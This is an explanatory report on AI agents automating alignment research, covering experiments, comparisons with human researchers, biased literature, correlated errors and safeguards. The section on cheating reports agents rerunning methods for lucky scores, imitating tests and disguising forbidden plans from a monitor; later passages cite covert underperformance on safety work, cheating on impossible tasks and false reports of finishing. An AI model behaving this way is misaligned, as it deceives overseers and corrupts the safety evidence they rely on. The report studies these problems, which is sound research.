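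In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached a safety score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the same Petri score that Chen and colleagues used for the comparison. Anthropic's full training also has to prevent many problems that this score does not measure.

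### Attempts to cheat

Chen and colleagues had models read the record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, much as Epoch AI's agents had done. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents wrote training data that imitated a test, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a winning method.

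The agents probably had less opportunity to cheat than those in the weak-to-strong experiment. They submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could not work out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time. But the 2.4 per cent figure includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

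An agent can also undermine research by doing it badly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

### The agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had published on at least one of the ten faults and had up to eight hours to write a detailed proposal. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. Chen's team implemented each idea, trained the target model with it three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

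The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. The two could be quite similar. For deception, both trained the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure from the user. The agents' method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, to teach the model to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

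This comparison strongly favours the agents because they had many more attempts. They had about 150 methods scored per run, while people contributed about four ideas per fault. Even if human and agent ideas were equally good, with a mean score of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 150 agent ideas would score about 46 on average and the best of four human ideas about 30.

The agents could also learn from their failures. If an idea improved results on two tests but not a third, its overall score was zero. An agent would see which test hadn't improved and could revise the idea in the next round, but the people never saw their results. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small change.

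Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not treat the result as a direct comparison, but it does show that many cheap attempts can beat a few expensive proposals when a reliable score is available. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs, while the researchers received $150 an hour. One could compare the quality of the ideas by scoring the agents' first proposals against the human ones, but comparing agents with human researchers would require giving people the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

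### Starting from a human idea

Clark (2026) wrote in the newsletter *Import AI 454* that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role left to people in the weak-to-strong experiment. Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents needed this help. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could later change or abandon it. Both groups did about equally well.

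Giving each agent in a team a different human idea did not help either. On jailbreaks, the teams that started with five different ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The agents tended strongly to settle on one approach, usually the most common one in the literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper.

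Wen and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agents made faster progress and reached a higher score when each received a different research direction, while agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues gave only vague directions, which left the agents free to develop their own methods. In their preliminary tests, agents did much worse when given specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Chen and colleagues' agents were also based on a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, which could also have contributed to the difference. Chance may also explain part of it, since Wen and colleagues compared only one team of nine agents in each condition.

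The result shows only that one more human idea made little difference when the agents already had substantial human input. Every agent read a survey of published work, nearly all of it presumably by people, and people had chosen the faults, tests and rules, so the result does not show that agents can do without human ideas.

### Work without a score

Agents have automated the search for training methods when people supplied a known fault and several good tests for it. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without exploiting flaws in the evaluations.

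People still did most of that design work. Before accepting a test, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that the labels were correct and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. Petri can invent new scenarios, but it needs a description of the fault and a scoring guide. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic evaluation, but their experiments did not test whether agents could do this well.

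Neither experiment asked agents to write an overall safety assessment or do other conceptual work, such as identifying a new way AI could become dangerous. The agents that wrote papers on two open machine learning questions had more freedom, and both papers received clear rejections, but that work was still experimental rather than conceptual.

Researchers have proposed several ways to test conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes and code from a completed research project, with the conclusion removed, and comparing the agent's next steps with those the researchers took. They also suggest testing whether agents can combine related evidence by having them forecast sets of events that tend to occur together. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle errors in philosophical arguments and checking whether people who missed the errors on their own can find them with AI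 help.

These tests have known answers, unlike a new argument about AI safety, which usually has none. But Carlsmith points out that some ideas once seemed purely conceptual and later became testable, such as the worry that a model might fake good behaviour during training. Researchers could ask a model for new arguments of this kind, have it state the predictions that follow from each, and wait for experiments to show which predictions were right. This would take years for some arguments and would not work for predictions that only a dangerous system could confirm.

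## How these failures would affect automated alignment research

An agent that only has to raise a score can rely on its own experiments, but an overall safety assessment also has to draw on published studies. If those studies leave out failures or share a mistake, the assessment can be badly wrong, and a developer may then release a dangerous system because the evidence made it look safe.

### Is the alignment literature biased?

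Chauhan estimated the null result gap for drug discovery, psychology and cancer biology, but not for alignment research. So the claim that alignment papers over-report success is an inference from how the field works and from what happens in neighbouring fields.

*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, for much the same reasons as other scientists, though it gives no count. Alignment researchers face the same incentives. They also have a practical reason not to publish when a training method fails, since a bug or poor settings may have caused the failure.

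The most direct measurement comes from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which checked only ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Only one of the ten met Navaie's standard for complete reporting, although nine discussed their limitations in some substance. Navaie coded the papers alone and is now running a larger study with a second coder. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, so following each paper for a few years and counting later replications would be more informative.

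There is better evidence that the field concentrates on a few topics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities. None of the 2,182 safety papers named these communities. Of the safety papers, 72 per cent were about interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 (1.3 per cent) were about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or control (limiting the harm a misaligned system could do). Automated metrics appeared in 94 per cent of the safety papers and audits in 0.4 per cent.

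Silva's count leaves out preprints and forum posts. Bowkis and colleagues cite many of these, so the full literature probably contains a larger share of work on scheming and control than Silva found. An agent that searches only conference papers would miss most of that work. Silva also found that 59 per cent of the safety papers appeared in 2025, so other teams have had little time to test them.

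Companies produce much of this research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 corporate and 438 academic papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The corporate papers were mostly about alignment and testing. A company may have commercial reasons to keep a failed safety method private, and outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a model they can't access. The count doesn't show how often either problem occurs.

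Results can also go out of date. A training method may work on the model in the paper and do nothing for its successor. That may have happened in the weak-to-strong experiment, where a method that had worked earlier made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

A proper estimate of the missing results would start from a list of projects made before anyone knew their outcomes. Franco and colleagues used such a list for survey experiments, and AI safety funders and fellowship programmes have them too. Someone could trace each project and record whether it led to a paper, a forum post or nothing.

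### What the failures look like in alignment research

Suppose a paper reports that a training method halves deception in a small model. Two other teams try the method on newer models and find no effect. One mentions this in a forum post, and the other publishes nothing. An agent then searches an index of papers, finds the original and three papers that build on it, and lists the method in a safety assessment as a proven protection. Chauhan calls proposing a refuted idea as a promising one "confident rediscovery". An expert could easily correct one such mistake, but agents could produce thousands, more than the available experts can check.

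Researchers have observed a mild case of agents giving an old idea a new name. The best method against deception from Chen and colleagues' agents was called "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". At its core, it trains a model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. A 2024 paper had already done this under the name "bias-augmented consistency training". The agent cited that paper and added a refinement, so this was not hidden copying. But a person or program that counted approaches by title would count these as two different approaches.

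Chen and colleagues also had LLM judges with web search score the novelty of methods from 1 to 100. The agents' best methods for sycophancy and power seeking scored 39 and 42, about the same as the human ideas (36 and 41). A score between 21 and 40 means a close variant of published work or an obvious combination. When the system accepted only proposals that a judge rated novel enough, the winning methods scored 64 and 66, partly because the filter selected for much the same rating. In conversations with Petri, the more novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the more novel method for sycophancy was worse than its ordinary counterpart and barely better than no training.

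Researchers have also observed agents converging on one method. This was clearest for sycophancy, but 95 per cent of the methods for power seeking also trained the model to prefer one answer over another. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues measured how evenly the agents used eight families of methods. Early in the run, the teams given five different human ideas used the equivalent of 3.7 families equally, but this fell to about 1.3 by the second half.

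The crowding did not seem to lower the agents' scores. It would do more harm in a safety assessment if someone counted a hundred successes of one method as independent evidence that the problem is solved.

Suppose a company uses a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A useful null hypothesis would be that the probe catches no more deception than a monitor that reads only the model's text. If every agent proposes a better probe and none proposes this null hypothesis, nobody will find out whether the company needs a probe at all. Chen and colleagues' agents had no reason to propose such a hypothesis, because their task rewarded only improvements.

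Null hypotheses matter especially in this field because a safety claim is a claim that something is absent. Navaie points out that alignment research has to show what a system will not do, whereas most AI research has to show what a system can do. If 1,000 tests find no harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (3 ÷ 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence), or 3,000 harmful actions in a million tasks. Even this limit holds only if the system behaves the same way in use as in tests.

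### How an assessment could be wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but false safety assessment even if no agent is scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as checking a proof, where experts agree about what counts as correct, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong.

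An example might be judging how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a much larger one. People have often judged such questions badly. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence, until experiments eventually corrected them. In alignment research, the correction might come only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

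Training on human approval teaches an agent to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain in single results are mostly ones reviewers miss. Suppose a set of papers contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, or 50 in total. If training then eliminates the obvious errors, reviewers will find only five. The work will appear to have a tenth as many errors, but reviewers will still miss 45 subtle ones.

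Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer may not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a test file "scheming_test.py", from which the model would learn that it was being tested. Agents might eventually make arguments that people cannot follow. If agents also invent the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it.

Current models make many errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29 per cent of the time. But people caught these errors, so the figures do not measure how many errors go unnoticed.

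An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose ten papers each provide some evidence that the next system is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. If the theory is wrong, the ten papers may all be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of such correlation:

- Agents may share weights, training data and the reward model that trained them.
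- Human reviewers may share blind spots.
- Studies may share methods and assumptions.

Some links between studies are easy to find, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique. Others may be invisible until something changes. For example, many studies might assume that a system cannot manipulate its own training, and all of them would fail at once if a new system learned to do so. Basing the assessment on a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment then depends on an agent's judgement of which papers are key.

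Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do these tasks reliably, and see two possible ways to train them. Developers could train agents on easier tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But to check whether it had, they would need to be able to judge the harder task. Developers could instead divide a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods do not recombine correlated parts well.

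Most of this argument is conceptual. The claim about correlated errors is the easiest part to test, and researchers have measured such errors in related tasks.

### What 20 correlated studies are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for how many independent sources a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

k is the number of sources and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For 20 studies with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 3. Adding more studies of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

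The effect on a safety assessment can be enormous. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each study on its own would double the odds that it is safe. If the 20 studies were independent, the odds would rise to about a million to one. If they are worth only three studies, the odds rise to eight to one, which leaves an 11 per cent chance that the system is unsafe. (This calculation assumes normally distributed errors.)

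The 0.3 is assumed, not measured in alignment studies. The nearest measurements come from tests that give several language models the same questions. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) describes the same kind of test with 32 models. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data for online shops. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions about real events.

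| Source | Number of judges or forecasters | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first of three datasets | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | – | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 (from the formula) |

Agreement between such models is weak evidence that they are right. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were correct 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been correct 99.99 per cent of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation between the judges.

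The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate ones. Both tested models that are now old.

Some of these correlations probably overstate shared bias. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so if several models share a reasonable reading that differs from the majority's, it counts as a shared error. In Spiro's test, any two cautious forecasters would have highly correlated errors, because the same surprising events would prove both wrong. If two forecasters said 50 per cent every time, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even though neither was biased.

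Alignment studies also differ from judges answering a fixed question. A study that collects new data can be wrong for reasons of its own, which would lower the correlation between studies' errors, while a shared theory or testing tool would raise it. Researchers could measure this correlation by having several agents and several human teams study questions whose answers later become known, then comparing their errors.

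### Can agents check the evidence themselves?

Agents that can run experiments may not need to trust the papers. Kirgis and colleagues provide some support for this idea. They found five cases in which a subagent, an agent working for the main one, invented or misreported a result. The main agent had been instructed to double-check this work, and it caught all five.

Reproducing other people's results is much harder. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce machine learning papers and found that they succeeded much less often when no code was available. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15 per cent of the papers that the agents had to reimplement. People find this difficult too. *RECLAIM* cites an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 per cent) without using the original code.

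For now, agents are more useful for confirming results than for refuting them, because an agent's failure to replicate a paper is only weak evidence that the paper is wrong. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday that replicated some claims but failed on several that its developers were confident were sound. Suppose 60 per cent of the papers in a field are right, and an agent reproduces 15 per cent of the right ones and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. A failed attempt then lowers the chance that a paper is right from 60 to 56 per cent, while a successful one raises it to 96 per cent.

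Experiments reduce dependence on a biased literature, but they can't show how far a result applies to a system nobody can safely test. They may also all rest on the same false assumption.

Another reply is that researchers can check measured targets on tests and models the agents have never seen. This reply is strong for known faults, since the methods Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on hidden tests and larger models. But it depends on using several good measures. In a further experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each tried to improve the result of a single test. The median agent's best method closed 69, 24 or 79 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the test. The winning methods hardly changed the average result on three other tests of the same fault.

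*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that changing the scoring procedure altered the results more than changing the set of prompts did. Models in the middle of the ranking often changed places. A method that passes a test on an unseen model may therefore fail under a different scoring procedure. Researchers also have no test for a fault that nobody has discovered.

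### Do people do any better?

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research shares many of these biases. People wrote most of the literature that concentrates on few topics, and Chen and colleagues attribute their agents' crowding to the dominant methods in that literature. Spiro found that human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release were too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' later forecasts. That comparison used only five topics, but it fits the idea that models learned their biases from people.

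People may still make more independent errors than models do. Spiro cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, well below the 0.77 among the three models, although the human figures come from other research. In Kohli's tests, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models, but this comparison favours people because the annotators' own majority defined the correct answers. Errors are therefore probably more correlated among agents than within human teams, but the size of the difference in alignment research is unknown.

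Agents might do better than people at using records of failure. Lee argues that leaving failed studies in the file drawer made sense when finding a record of one took more effort than repeating the study. Language models can read thousands of such records with little effort. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where their agents shared every result, good or bad, the agents closed 17 per cent of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23 per cent. Removing the initial literature survey lowered the result from 29 to 21 per cent.

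Each of these conditions had only one run, and the forum contained successes as well as failures, so the experiment does not show whether the records of failure helped. A better test would give one team the full forum and another team only the successes. Outside such experiments, someone first has to record the failures. According to Lee, deciding what a useful failure report should contain in each field is an unsolved problem.

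### Safeguards and their costs

The most basic safeguard is a public register of alignment experiments, including failed ones. Each entry would name the model and its version, because a failure on an old model may not apply to a new one. Agents can easily write the entries from their logs. Dangerous or commercially sensitive entries would be harder to handle. For example, a list of failed defences against jailbreaks would help attackers. Navaie proposes that researchers who withhold something state what it is, why they are withholding it, how a qualified reviewer can see it and when they will reconsider. Someone would have to run that process, and reviewers outside the company would still see less than those inside.

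Navaie also proposes that every major safety claim undergo at least one hostile replication, in which an independent team tries to break the result. Agents could do this fairly cheaply for small models. For the largest models, it requires a lot of computing power, as well as access that companies may not want to give. A company that adopted the rule by itself would bear costs and delays that other companies avoid, so Navaie treats adoption as a problem of coordination between companies.

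The replicating team should use different models and methods from the original one. In the example with 20 studies, doubling the number of studies to 40 raises the effective number only from 3.0 to 3.1, while keeping 20 studies and reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.15 raises it to 5.2. Using another developer's models should help somewhat, since *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. However, this may mean using a weaker model or showing unreleased research to a competitor's system.

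Weaker models can improve a panel of judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd individually. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and slightly improved its accuracy. Choosing the replacements required questions with known human answers, and few such questions exist for the hardest alignment judgements.

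Developers with access to models' internal activity have another option, though outside auditors often lack this access. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a detector that examines the internal activity of two models used to check claims. It ranks the claims that both models accept by how likely it is that both are wrong, so people could check the most suspicious claims first.

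Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test that developers could use to estimate how many errors their reviewers miss. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. If the second team finds 40 of 50 planted errors, its detection rate is 80 per cent for errors of that kind, but natural errors may be harder to find. The exercise takes up skilled reviewers' time, and the planted errors must never reach the real assessment.

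Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large collection of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the full collection from these studies alone, and better predictions would earn a higher score. But a high score would show only that the condensed version matches the collection. If the collection leaves out failed replications, the condensed version will too.

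Null hypotheses should be tested by comparing each proposed protection with a baseline that could show it has no effect. The deception probe, for example, could be compared with a monitor that reads only text and with a version of the probe trained on random labels. These comparisons add large experiments that are unlikely to raise anyone's score.

The people who write the overall safety assessment should record which models, data, tools and assumptions each study shares with the others. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that link each claim to its evidence and attach probabilities to the links. The assessors can change one assumption and see how much of the evidence no longer holds. Building such a network takes expert time, many of its probabilities will be guesses, and it can't include a shared flaw that nobody has noticed.

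The assessors can allow for unknown flaws by repeating the calculation with different correlations. In the example with 20 studies, the chance that the system is unsafe is less than 1 per cent if the correlation is 0.1 and about 21 per cent if it is 0.5. If the release decision depends on which figure is right, the developer needs evidence from a different kind of study, and may have to delay the release to get it.
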